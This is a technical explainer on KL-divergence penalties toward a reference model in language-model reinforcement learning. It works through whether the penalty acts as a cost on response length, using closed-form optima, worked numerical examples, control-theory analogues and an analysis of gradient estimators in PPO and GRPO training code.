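# KL penalties toward a reference model and the cost of extra steps in language-model reinforcement learning

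## The penalty, the reference model and the question

A KL penalty is a term in the reinforcement learning of language models that lowers the reward as the model being trained drifts from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the same model made before this training begins. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most popular way to restrain the training, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

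Training code computes the penalty for each token and sums it over the response. A longer response adds more terms to the sum, but a term is zero when the model being trained and the reference model give the token the same probability. It is therefore unclear whether the penalty discourages length itself or differences from the reference model.

### Tokens, rewards and free steps

A language model writes by drawing one token at a time, each a word or a piece of a word, from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. The model is a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The stop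 token (EOS) ends the response, and the stopping probability at any point in the text is the probability the model gives to that token. A response that never reaches a stop token continues until it hits a length cap.

The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response. In RLHF it is the score that a reward model, trained on human comparisons, gives to the finished text. In mathematics and programming it is often a verifiable reward, which an automatic check sets to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward is undiscounted, it counts the same however many steps came before it. A step here is one token or, in agent tasks, one action made of many tokens, such as a search query.

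With such a reward, extra tokens do not lower the return. Ayoub and colleagues point out that the undiscounted return is the probability of success, so two policies that always solve a problem both score exactly 1, even if one takes 300 tokens and the other 3,000. If the longer policy succeeded 71% of the time and the shorter 70%, the longer one would score higher, and it still would at 30,000 tokens if the cap allowed that many.

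There are two direct ways to put a price on steps, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets them side by side. One is an explicit length cost, a fixed amount subtracted for every token. The other is a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which multiplies the final reward by γ once for each step of delay. Ayoub and colleagues show that for γ close to 1 the discounted return is approximately

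p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)),

where p is the success probability and L the average length of a successful response. Each added step therefore takes a fraction of about 1 − γ off the value of a success. They describe a small cost per step as equivalent to discounting, though the two come apart on failures: a discounted zero is still zero, while an explicit length cost charges a failed response for every token and so makes quick failure better than slow failure. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* warns of just this, a model that learns to break off early to save on the penalty.

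### The divergence in numbers

Suppose that at some point in a text only two tokens are possible, the word "and" or the stop token. The reference model gives each a probability of one half. Training has made the policy more likely to choose "and".

| Next token | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio (nats) | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.470 | +0.376 |
| stop token | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.916 | −0.183 |
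| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | | 0.193 |

The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the policy's probability for a token divided by the reference model's, measured in nats. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, weighted by how often the policy draws each token, and here it is 0.193 nats. This average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The log-ratio for a single draw can be negative, however. If the policy draws the stop token, the log-ratio is −0.916, so the penalty term for that token adds to the reward.

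The order of the two models also matters. Weighting by the reference model's probabilities, and inverting the ratio to match, gives 0.223 nats. The usual penalty, which Lambert calls the reverse KL, weights by the policy's samples. It grows large when the policy gives high probability to text to which the reference model gives little.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio of the response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The penalised reward is

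R = r − β · Σ log( π(token) / ρ(token) ),

where r is the reward for the response, π the policy, ρ the reference model, and each probability depends on the prompt and the text so far. The coefficient β converts nats into units of reward. (The best possible policy for this objective has a closed form, in which the reward reweights the reference model's own distribution over responses.)

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used β = 0.03 when training a model to summarise Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward model so that its scores on the reference model's text had a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty for 10 nats of divergence was 0.3 standard deviations of reward. In another task, continuing a story in a cheerful tone, they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats over a 24-token continuation. That is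 about 0.42 nats per token, equivalent to each sampled token being about 1.5 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms account for most of the relevant training runs. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), samples responses, estimates each token's advantage (how much better or worse than expected things went after it), and adjusts the token's probability accordingly. It estimates the advantage using a value function, a second network that predicts the return-to-go, which is the sum of all rewards and penalties from a given token to the end. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update. The original paper also tested a KL term as an alternative to clipping and found that it worked less well. That term limits individual updates by comparing the policy with its own version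 before the update, while the penalty toward a fixed reference model limits the total distance the policy moves.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function. For each question the policy produces a group of responses, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of four is correct, its advantage is about +1.73 and the others each get about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward at each token, where PPO for language models usually puts it, to a separate term in the loss. This change affects whether later penalties can count against earlier choices.

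### Why the penalty exists

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the idea to models that generate sequences. They first trained a small network on 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of melody, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. They knew that the rules were incomplete, and that a network that followed only the rules would lose what it had learned from real songs. In a comparison run that used only the rules, the notes chosen had an average probability of roughly 0.026 under the original network, about what a random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. They penalised divergence from the original network to retain what it had learned from the songs and to keep the output varied.

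Their second experiment, on strings that encode molecules, is more relevant to length. The network learned to collect reward with trivial strings, such as a single nitrogen atom or an endless chain of carbons. Jaques and colleagues added separate penalties, including one for strings shorter than any in the training data. So length did need attention in this early work, but the concern was that outputs would be too short, and they did not rely on the KL term to prevent that.

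Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to a large pretrained language model and human judgments. They say the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for keeping its choices spread out. It also keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are valid, since a reward model has learned from a limited range of text and can be badly wrong outside it. In the story tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the human raters were judging only style. Without it, a policy trained to produce positive sentiment wrote gibberish. One continuation began with an exclamation mark and the word "These" three times over.

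A bug showed the same thing by accident. It flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have led to nonsense, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty still worked as intended. The model produced fluent text that was as offensive as it could make it.

Their list does not include brevity, and their set-up gave the penalty little room to affect length. Story continuations had a fixed window of 24 tokens and needed a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. Summaries could run to 75 tokens and needed a line break between tokens 55 and 75. Text without the required full stop or line break in that range received a fixed score of −1.

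In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) end each summary at the policy's stop token and give an undiscounted reward for the whole summary. They say the penalty again acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy's summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second purpose guards against over-optimisation, which they also measured. As they optimised harder against a reward model, human raters at first preferred the results, then liked them less, and finally the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

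Even with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.05, the summaries grew longer and clustered near the upper end of the permitted length. The reward model favored length more than human judges did. When people edited a summary to be both better and shorter, the reward model preferred the edit 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. The penalty may have slowed the lengthening, but this result does not show whether it did.

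None of the three works gives brevity as a reason for the penalty, so its designers did not intend it to shorten responses, though it could still have that effect. The original reasons for the penalty are also weaker with verifiable rewards, which are harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the penalty.

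### Two readings of the sum

On the length reading, the KL penalty discourages extra steps because it grows with the length of a response. A trained policy differs at least slightly from its reference model at almost every token, and the average divergence at a token is never negative, so each further token adds to the penalty on average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model trained with GRPO, makes a version of this argument in comparing GRPO with PPO. It argues that PPO penalises the divergence accumulated over a response and so may unintentionally penalise length.

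On the departure reading, the KL penalty applies only where the policy's distribution differs from the reference model's. Where the two match, the log-ratio is zero for every token, so a policy identical to its reference can write 10,000 tokens without penalty. Jaques and colleagues also trained a network with the reference model's log-probability alone as the reward for staying close. A log-probability is never above zero, so that scheme penalizes every token to which the reference model gives a probability below 1, including ordinary ones. The KL penalty also subtracts the policy's own log-probability from that reward, so the two terms cancel wherever the distributions match.

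The formula is the same under both readings, which differ on how much the next token typically adds to the penalty once training has moved the policy. If the divergence is spread evenly over a response, the penalty will behave much like a penalty on length in practice. If the divergence is concentrated in a few places, a response can grow much longer between them while adding almost nothing to the penalty.

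The answer matters because reducing the reward for each extra step limits how long a detour can be and still be worth taking. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and an extra stretch of reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point. If tokens don't reduce the reward, the extra reasoning is worthwhile at any length. If each token reduces the reward by 0.00001, it is worthwhile only up to 1,000 tokens. Reducing the reward for delay does seem to change how models search. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that with a lower discount factor on the reward for correct answers, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that did not lead to an answer at once. The same logic applies to agents, whose steps are actions rather than tokens. *IterResearch* (2025) uses a discount factor of 0.995 per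 action, and in its worked example the same early step earns 7.8% more in a short trajectory than in a long one, which is about the effect of fifteen actions of discounting.

For the 2020 summaries, the choice between the two readings made little practical difference. If every token carried 0.01 nats of divergence, a 48-token summary at β = 0.05 would lose 0.024 units of reward. DeepSeek trained the first version of its reasoning model with a cap of 32,768 tokens per response, later doubled, and responses grew steadily longer during training. At the same divergence per token and the same β, a 10,000-token response would lose 5 units, five times the usual reward for a correct answer. If only 200 of those tokens departed from the reference model, each by 0.01 nats, the response would lose 0.1 units, and the other 9,800 tokens would add no penalty.

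## Work out what a longer response pays

Algebra settles much of the disagreement between the length reading and the departure reading. The calculation assumes that training maximises the penalised reward R exactly, so a penalty late in a response counts in full against the earlier choices that led to it. Much training code does something slightly different, but the exact case is the baseline for judging any training method.

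### Adding up the penalty

The log-ratio of a complete response y is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, including the one for the stop token. Averaging each term while holding the text before it fixed gives the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. The divergence over whole responses is therefore

KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[ Σ KL( πₜ ‖ ρₜ ) ],

where πₜ and ρₜ are the two distributions for token t, the sum runs up to and including the stop token, and E is the average over the policy's responses. This identity is the chain rule for KL divergence. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, use it for systems that move from state to state, such as a robot arm. They set the cost of each move to its log-ratio against the system's uncontrolled behaviour, and the costs add up to one divergence between whole trajectories.

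Each term is zero where the two models agree and positive where they differ. The total equals the mean length times the average divergence per token, which makes per-token figures easy to misread. Suppose a policy's responses average 1,000 tokens and a total divergence of 5 nats, or 0.005 nats per token. If the responses double in length and the two models agree on all the added text, the total stays at 5 nats and the per-token figure halves. A per-token figure that stays at 0.005 after the same doubling means the total has risen to 10 nats.

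However, a policy's average response length can't differ from the reference's without some KL penalty. The stop token is part of the vocabulary, so two models that assign the same token probabilities at every point write responses of the same average length. A policy that writes longer responses must differ from the reference somewhere, even if only in how often it stops.

When an agent acts in an environment, the environment's replies between actions have the same probabilities under the policy and the reference model, given the same history. They therefore cancel out of the log-ratio, and each action contributes only the sum of its own tokens' log-ratios. A tenth search query adds nothing to the total if the reference model was as likely as the policy to make it at that point.

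### The best possible policy

Among all policies, the one with the highest average penalised reward is

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this definition for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z. Substitute that into the penalised reward of any policy π. The reference cancels, leaving

average R = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

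The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the same formula by setting derivatives to zero, and adds the condition that the reference must give nonzero probability to every response the policy uses. Language models normally meet this condition, though the probability of a particular response can be extremely small. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the formula for complete agent trajectories.

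Response length does not appear in the formula. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

π*(a) / π*(b) = ρ(a) / ρ(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

If two responses earn the same reward, their relative odds under the optimal policy are the same as under the reference, even if one has 300 tokens and the other 3,000. A response's probability under the reference, ρ(a), is a product over tokens, so it shrinks as the response grows. But there are also far more possible long responses, and their probabilities add up to the share of the reference's responses that are long. If 20% of the reference's responses exceed 3,000 tokens and every response earns the same reward, 20% of the optimal policy's responses exceed 3,000 tokens too.

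Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. The prior covers response length as well as wording, and only the reward can shift it. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, even if the reward measures human preferences perfectly.

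A verifiable reward makes the effect on length easy to calculate. If the reference solves a problem 30% of the time and β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the odds of any correct response against any incorrect one by exp(20), about 485 million, so the optimal policy is practically always correct. The relative odds among correct responses don't change, so the optimal policy's mean length is the mean length of the reference's correct responses.

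The divergence is −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats, which reduces the reward by 0.06 whether responses get longer or shorter. If the reference's correct responses average 3,000 tokens and its incorrect ones 2,000, the mean length rises from 2,300 to 3,000. If those averages are swapped, the mean falls from 2,700 to 2,000. Lowering β further would hardly change the optimal policy for this problem, because that policy is already almost always correct.

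The calculation works because the divergence splits into two parts. *Quantifying brain state transition cost via Schrödinger Bridge*, a neuroscience paper, makes a similar split for a system that moves between states. One part covers a trajectory's endpoints, and the other covers the path between them. The path part is zero if the controlled system travels between given endpoints just as the uncontrolled system would. For a reasoning model, the endpoint could be the final answer. A policy is penalized for reaching some answers more often than the reference does, but reaching them through the reference's usual reasoning adds no penalty, however long that reasoning is.

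All this describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target badly from failing to approximate it. If a penalised run produces much longer responses than the formula implies, the reward may favour length, or training may have stopped short of the optimum.

### Adding a real price per token

An explicit length cost c takes cT off the reward of a response with T tokens. The closed form holds for any reward, so it is enough to replace r with r − cT:

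π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−cT/β) / Z.

The extra factor shrinks with every token, including tokens that the reference would have generated. Even if all responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy therefore generates shorter responses than the reference, whereas with the KL penalty alone it would match the reference.

Discounting the final reward gives a third optimum, with the factor exp(γ^(T−1) · r/β). This factor shrinks as a correct response gets longer but stays at 1 for a failed response of any length.

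The table shows how far the odds of a 1,500-token response against a 1,000-token one fall relative to the reference model, using β = 0.05, c = 0.0005 and γ = 0.999.

| Objective | Both responses correct (r = 1) | Both responses wrong (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | No change | No change |
| KL penalty and explicit length cost | Odds divided by 148 | Odds divided by 148 |
| KL penalty and discounted reward | Odds divided by 18 | No change |

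The length factor depends on c/β, so lowering β while keeping c fixed strengthens the length penalty at the optimum. At β = 0.025, the same 500 tokens would divide the odds by about 22,000.

### The price of not stopping

How little can a policy pay for longer responses? Suppose the reference stops with probability h = 0.01 at every token, whatever the text, so its responses average 100 tokens. The policy chooses among the other tokens in the same proportions as the reference but has its own stopping probability s. The divergence at each token is

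s · ln(s/h) + (1 − s) · ln( (1 − s)/(1 − h) ),

and the average response has 1/s tokens. For a mean length of 200, s is 0.005. The stop token contributes 0.005 × ln 0.5 = −0.00347, and continuing contributes 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.99) = +0.00501. The sum is about 0.0015 nats per token, or 0.31 nats per response.

| Policy's mean length | Stopping probability | Nats per token | Nats per response | Reward lost at β = 0.05 |
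|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.0039 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 0.31 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 0.34 |

The KL penalty also discourages shortening responses from 100 tokens to 50, because the policy then stops more often than the reference does. An explicit length penalty would encourage the same change.

A simple approximation covers all these cases. Let k be the policy's mean length divided by the reference's, so that s = h/k. The total divergence is exactly

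ln(s/h) + (1/s − 1) · ln( (1 − s)/(1 − h) ).

The first term is −ln k. When both stopping probabilities are small, the second logarithm is close to h − s, and multiplying it by roughly 1/s gives h/s − 1, which is k − 1. So

KL ≈ k − 1 − ln k.

The KL divergence added by longer responses depends only on the factor by which the mean length grows. Doubling the mean from 100 tokens to 200 adds about 0.31 nats, and so does doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000, although the second increase is a hundred times as many tokens. Lengthening responses by 10% adds only about 0.005 nats.

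With this reference, the policy with the lowest KL divergence for a given mean length has a constant stopping probability. This follows from the closed form with a reward proportional to length. Controlling length more tightly increases the divergence. A policy that always stops at exactly 100 tokens has the same mean length as the reference, but its divergence is 5.6 nats, of which 1.0 comes from never stopping early and 4.6 from always stopping at the hundredth token.

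Under the same approximation, raising the mean length by one token adds about h − s nats of KL. This is zero at the reference's own length, 0.005 nats at a mean of 200, and close to 0.01 nats for very long responses. The same limit follows from a single point in the text where the reference would stop with probability h. A policy that never stops there adds −ln(1 − h) nats, which is about h, the reference's probability of stopping, when h is small.

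In real text, the reference model's probability of stopping varies widely. In the middle of a sentence it might be one in a million, so continuing incurs a KL penalty of about a millionth of a nat. After a complete answer it might be 0.999, and the penalty for continuing is then 6.9 nats.

The example gives a rough test of whether the penalty can limit response length when the reward model favours longer responses. If every token adds b to the reward, the optimal stopping probability falls from h to about h − b/β. At β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.00025 per token lowers it from 0.01 to 0.005, which doubles the mean length. A bonus of about βh, or 0.0005, lowers it to zero, and responses run to the length cap. For a reference that averages 10,000 tokens, h is only 0.0001, so at the same β the bonus needed to reach the cap is about 0.000005 per token, or 0.05 per 10,000 tokens.

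The calculation also applies to agents if each step is an action. Suppose the reference ends its run with probability 0.2 at each action, so it averages five actions. A policy that averages ten actions but otherwise chooses them as the reference does has a divergence of 0.37 nats. The approximation gives 0.31 because it is less accurate when stopping probabilities are large.

### One departure, then ordinary text

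A language model's stopping probability is high in some places and almost zero in others, so training can lengthen responses in a different way. Suppose that at the end of an answer, the reference model gives the stop token a probability of 0.999 and the word "Wait", which could begin a second look at the problem, 0.001. Suppose also that training produces a policy that always writes "Wait" there.

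That choice adds −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, to the KL term. The policy then writes 500 more tokens, sampling each one exactly as the reference model would after the same text. Those tokens add nothing to the KL term, and neither would 5,000 of them. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty lowers the reward by 0.35 in both cases. An explicit length penalty of 0.0005 per token would subtract 0.25 for the 500 tokens and 2.5 for the 5,000.

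A policy that writes "Wait" only some of the time has a much smaller KL divergence from the reference model. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 10% gives a divergence of 0.37 nats, and raising it from 0.1% to 50% gives 2.8.

In the closed-form optimum, if the text after "Wait" reliably raises the reward by Δ, the odds of "Wait" against stopping grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β). The odds become even when Δ is 6.9β, which is 0.35 at β = 0.05 and 0.007 at β = 0.001. The number of tokens after "Wait" doesn't affect this threshold. With an explicit length penalty of c per token, Δ would also have to offset the total penalty for those tokens.

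Each re-check can add to the KL term. If the policy re-checks its answer five times, and the reference would have stopped with probability 0.999 each time, the five departures add 34.5 nats. The total is smaller if the reference gives "Wait" a higher probability after it has appeared once or twice.

### Where the charge comes close to a length penalty

The KL penalty most closely resembles an explicit length penalty when the reference gives no useful information about the next token. If the reference gives equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens, a deterministic policy has a KL divergence of ln 100,000 = 11.5 nats per token. For a less certain policy, the divergence is 11.5 nats minus the entropy of its next-token distribution, which measures how widely it spreads its choices. At β = 0.05, the deterministic policy loses 0.58 units of reward per token, so the penalty would outweigh the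 reward for anything beyond a very short response. But a policy that copies this reference and writes random tokens has no penalty, even though its responses would average 100,000 tokens because the stop token comes up once in 100,000 draws.

Selecting among complete responses lies at the opposite extreme. A policy that draws n responses from the reference and keeps the longest clearly favours length, but its divergence has a ceiling that does not depend on how long the responses are. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that picking the best of n samples by any reward has a divergence of at most

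ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which earlier work had treated as exact, can greatly overestimate the divergence. In their example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also calculated the divergence for picking the shortest of n translations, where the formula is again an upper bound.

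The longest of 16 samples averages about 337 tokens with the reference that stops with probability 0.01, and about 34,000 with a reference that averages 10,000 tokens. In both cases, the KL divergence from the reference is at most 1.84 nats, so the penalty is at most about 0.09 units of reward at β = 0.05. Lowering the stopping probability reaches the same mean length with a smaller divergence, about 1.2 nats.

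The ceiling rises if the selection happens repeatedly within a response. In blockwise best-of-n, the model draws n candidates for the next block of text, keeps the best, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues use the chain rule to show that the divergence is then at most the single-selection ceiling times the average number of blocks. With 16 candidates per block and 50 tokens per block, a 1,000-token response has 20 selections and a ceiling of 36.7 nats, and a 2,000-token response has twice that ceiling.

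Both readings can seem right because each fits one of the two kinds of selection. The penalty grows roughly in proportion to length when a policy steers its text at regular intervals, but not when it makes a single choice about the whole response, even if that choice is to make the response as long as possible.

### Control theory keeps the two costs apart

Control theorists, who study how to steer systems over time, worked with this kind of objective before it became standard for language models. They treated the penalty for taking time as separate from the penalty for departing from default behaviour.

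Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, lets a controller choose the probabilities of a system's next state directly. The system also has passive dynamics, meaning the probabilities it would follow with no control, and these play the part of the reference model. The cost of a step is

q(x) + KL(u ‖ p),

where x is the current state, u the controlled probabilities and p the passive ones. The state cost q(x) can be anything. The KL term has a fixed form, and it is zero when the controller leaves the system alone.

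Todorov's simplest example is a coin toss with a penalty of 1 for heads and none for tails. The controller can bias a fair coin, but the KL divergence from the fair coin is added to the penalty. The best probability of heads is 0.27. With β = 1 and a reward of −1 for heads, the closed form gives 0.5 × exp(−1) / (0.5 × exp(−1) + 0.5), which is also 0.27.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, include the KL term because without it the best controller would put all its probability on the state with the lowest cost, making the problem trivial. Korbak and colleagues give essentially the same reason for the penalty in language models. Neu and Gómez (2017), in *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, call the KL term the control cost and say that the state cost specifies the objective. *Linear reinforcement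 learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same two terms in a neuroscience model of planning.

In this framework, a step that follows the passive dynamics costs only what q assigns to it, as Todorov's example of finding the shortest route through a network shows. The passive dynamics there are a random walk, which moves to a random neighbour at each step. If q were zero everywhere, the best controller would leave the random walk alone and eventually reach the goal at no cost, however long that took. Todorov therefore sets q to 1 at every state except the goal. At a state where every available move lies on a shortest route, the controller can follow the random walk, so the KL cost is zero and the total cost is the number of steps. Another state in the example requires a deliberate move in one direction, which adds a KL cost of 0.6.

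To measure shortest paths this way, Todorov replaces the cost of 1 per step with a large constant and divides the total cost by it. The KL term introduces error, but *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014) explains that the KL costs are bounded, so the state costs dominate when the constant is large enough. The earlier paper tests the method on a 2003 map of 190,914 internet routers, with a constant of 40. Every estimate was too high by less than one step, so rounding down recovered all the true path lengths, which ranged from 1 to 15.

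Kappen and colleagues derive the matching formula for whole trajectories. At their optimum, a trajectory's probability is its probability under the uncontrolled system times the exponential of minus its summed state costs. If every step has the same state cost R, a trajectory of T steps gets the factor exp(−RT). An explicit length cost gives the same factor, with c/β in place of R.

Discounting is harder to include. Todorov solves the problem for four ways of adding up costs, and only the discounted version has a nonlinear equation. It discounts later KL costs along with later state costs, so the factors at successive steps no longer combine into one factor for the whole trajectory. The discounted optimum in the earlier table avoids this by discounting only the final reward.

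In Todorov's terms, the usual objective for language models has a state cost of zero at every token before the end and −r/β for the finished response. A designer who wants to penalize extra tokens has to include that penalty in the reward.

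## Check whether the penalty sits in the reward or in the loss

The closed-form optimum applies to a run that follows the exact gradient of the penalised reward, which training code rarely does. Many programs compute a correct value for the KL divergence but use it in a way that produces a different gradient, or none at all. Two runs with the same reference model and β can therefore affect response length very differently.

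The code can subtract the KL penalty from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that the optimiser lowers using gradients. This is the main thing to check, because a penalty late in a response can count against an earlier choice to keep writing if it is in the reward, but usually can't if it is in the loss.

### The local part and the future part

Write ℓₜ for the log-ratio of token t, and gₜ for the gradient of that token's log-probability, the change in parameters that makes the token more likely. The exact gradient of the divergence over whole responses is

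∇KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[ (Σₛ ℓₛ) · (Σₜ gₜ) ].

This multiplies every token's gradient by every token's log-ratio, but about half of the products average out. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the reason. When the policy draws token t, the earlier log-ratios are already fixed, and the average of gₜ over the possible tokens is zero because their probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is

∇KL = E[ Σₜ gₜ ℓₜ ] + E[ Σₜ gₜ (ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T) ].

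*GR-OPD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls these two terms local action matching and future state-visitation credit, building on a split in MiniLLM, an earlier distillation method. The local term moves the current token's distribution toward the reference. The future term makes a token less likely if large departures from the reference tend to follow it.

Suppose the policy that writes "Wait" where the reference would almost always stop also departs from the reference by 0.01 nats at each of the next 500 tokens. The log-ratio of "Wait" is 6.9 nats, and the future part adds 5 nats, or 0.25 units of reward at β = 0.05. If 5,000 such tokens follow, the future part grows to 2.5 units.

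An update with only the local part still pulls the policy toward the reference at each of the 500 tokens, but it doesn't discourage the policy from reaching them. The penalty can therefore be read as a penalty on length only if the update includes the future part. Without that part, even a large total divergence over a long response doesn't push the policy to stop sooner.

The sum of future log-ratios is also noisier than the immediate log-ratio. When two distributions are close, the mean square of the log-ratio is about twice the divergence, so at 0.01 nats per token a single log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If tokens vary independently, the sum over 2,000 tokens has a mean of 20 nats and a standard deviation of 6.3, and this sum multiplies the gradient of every early token. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) compares several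 compromises, including using only the immediate log-ratio and discounting later ones. A discount of 0.99 per token gives a log-ratio 500 tokens later a weight of 0.007.

### Three estimates of one divergence

Code can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy drew. Three estimates are in common use, all from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman. With u for the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's, they are

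k1 = −ln u

k2 = ½ (ln u)²

k3 = u − 1 − ln u.

k1 is the sampled log-ratio. k3 has the same average, because u averages 1 over the policy's own samples, but it is never negative and usually varies less. k2 is also never negative, and its average is close to the divergence when the two models are close. For the policy that gives "and" a probability of 0.8 and the stop token 0.2, with a reference of one half each, the values are:

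| Next token | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| stop token | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average under the policy | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |

A good estimate of the KL divergence can still give a bad gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain that the policy's parameters affect the average estimate by changing both the estimate for a given token and how often the policy draws that token. Differentiating an estimate in the loss captures only the change in the estimate. An estimate in the reward is held constant during differentiation, so the gradient captures only the change in how often the policy draws each token.

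When k1 is in the loss, its derivative is gₜ, which averages to zero, so the penalty has no effect on average for any β. The derivative of k2 is ℓₜgₜ, which is the local part of the gradient.

The derivative of k3 takes a little more work. Since u = ρ/π, the derivative of u is −u·g and the derivative of −ln u is g, so

∇k3 = (1 − u) · g.

Averaging over the tokens the policy might draw gives

Σ π (1 − ρ/π) g = Σ π g − Σ ρ g = −Σ ρ ∇ln π = ∇KL(ρ ‖ π).

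The sum Σ π g is zero, as before, so the result is the gradient of the forward KL, which weights by the reference model's probabilities. Code that differentiates k3 therefore reports an estimate of the reverse KL but minimises the forward KL. Tang and Munos add that it doesn't minimise the forward KL over whole responses, because that would require text sampled from the reference model.

In the two-token example, the calculation gives a single number for how strongly the penalty lowers the network's score for "and" relative to the stop token. A positive number means the penalty makes "and" less likely, which moves the policy back toward the reference.

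| Estimate | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.222 | −0.050 |
| k3 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

The exact value is 0.222. Putting k3 in the reward gives −0.078, which has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. The policy in this example stops too rarely, yet k3 subtracts 0.584 from the reward when it stops and only 0.095 when it continues. k1 instead adds 0.916 for stopping. Putting k3 in the loss gives 0.300, so using k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the exact value (−0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222). *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derives this result in general for responses sampled from the current policy.

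### Penalties in the reward

PPO-style RLHF subtracts β·k1 from the reward at each token and credits each token with its return-to-go. If the rewards are undiscounted and the samples come from the current policy, this gives both parts of the gradient. A value function that predicts the remaining penalties can reduce the noise.

A simpler approach subtracts the sum of all the token penalties from the response's reward, then compares the result with those of other responses to the same prompt. Each token then also receives the penalties from earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues prove that giving every token the full sum still yields the exact gradient on average, because the earlier penalties cancel.

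Suppose two responses to the same prompt have 200 and 2,000 tokens, and both diverge from the reference by 0.01 nats per token. Their total divergences are 2 and 20 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalties are 0.1 and 1.0, so the longer response's penalty equals the reward for a correct answer. At β = 0.001, the penalties are 0.002 and 0.02, and the longer response has the higher expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 1.8 percentage points.

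GRPO complicates this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If both siblings are correct, their rewards at β = 0.001 are 0.998 and 0.98. Each is 0.009 from the average, and the standard deviation is also 0.009, so the advantages are +1 and −1. At β = 0.05 the rewards are 0.9 and 0, but the advantages are the same. When siblings tie on correctness, the penalty alone determines their advantages, and lowering β doesn't shrink those advantages until the standard deviation is so small that the constant added to prevent division by zero becomes significant.

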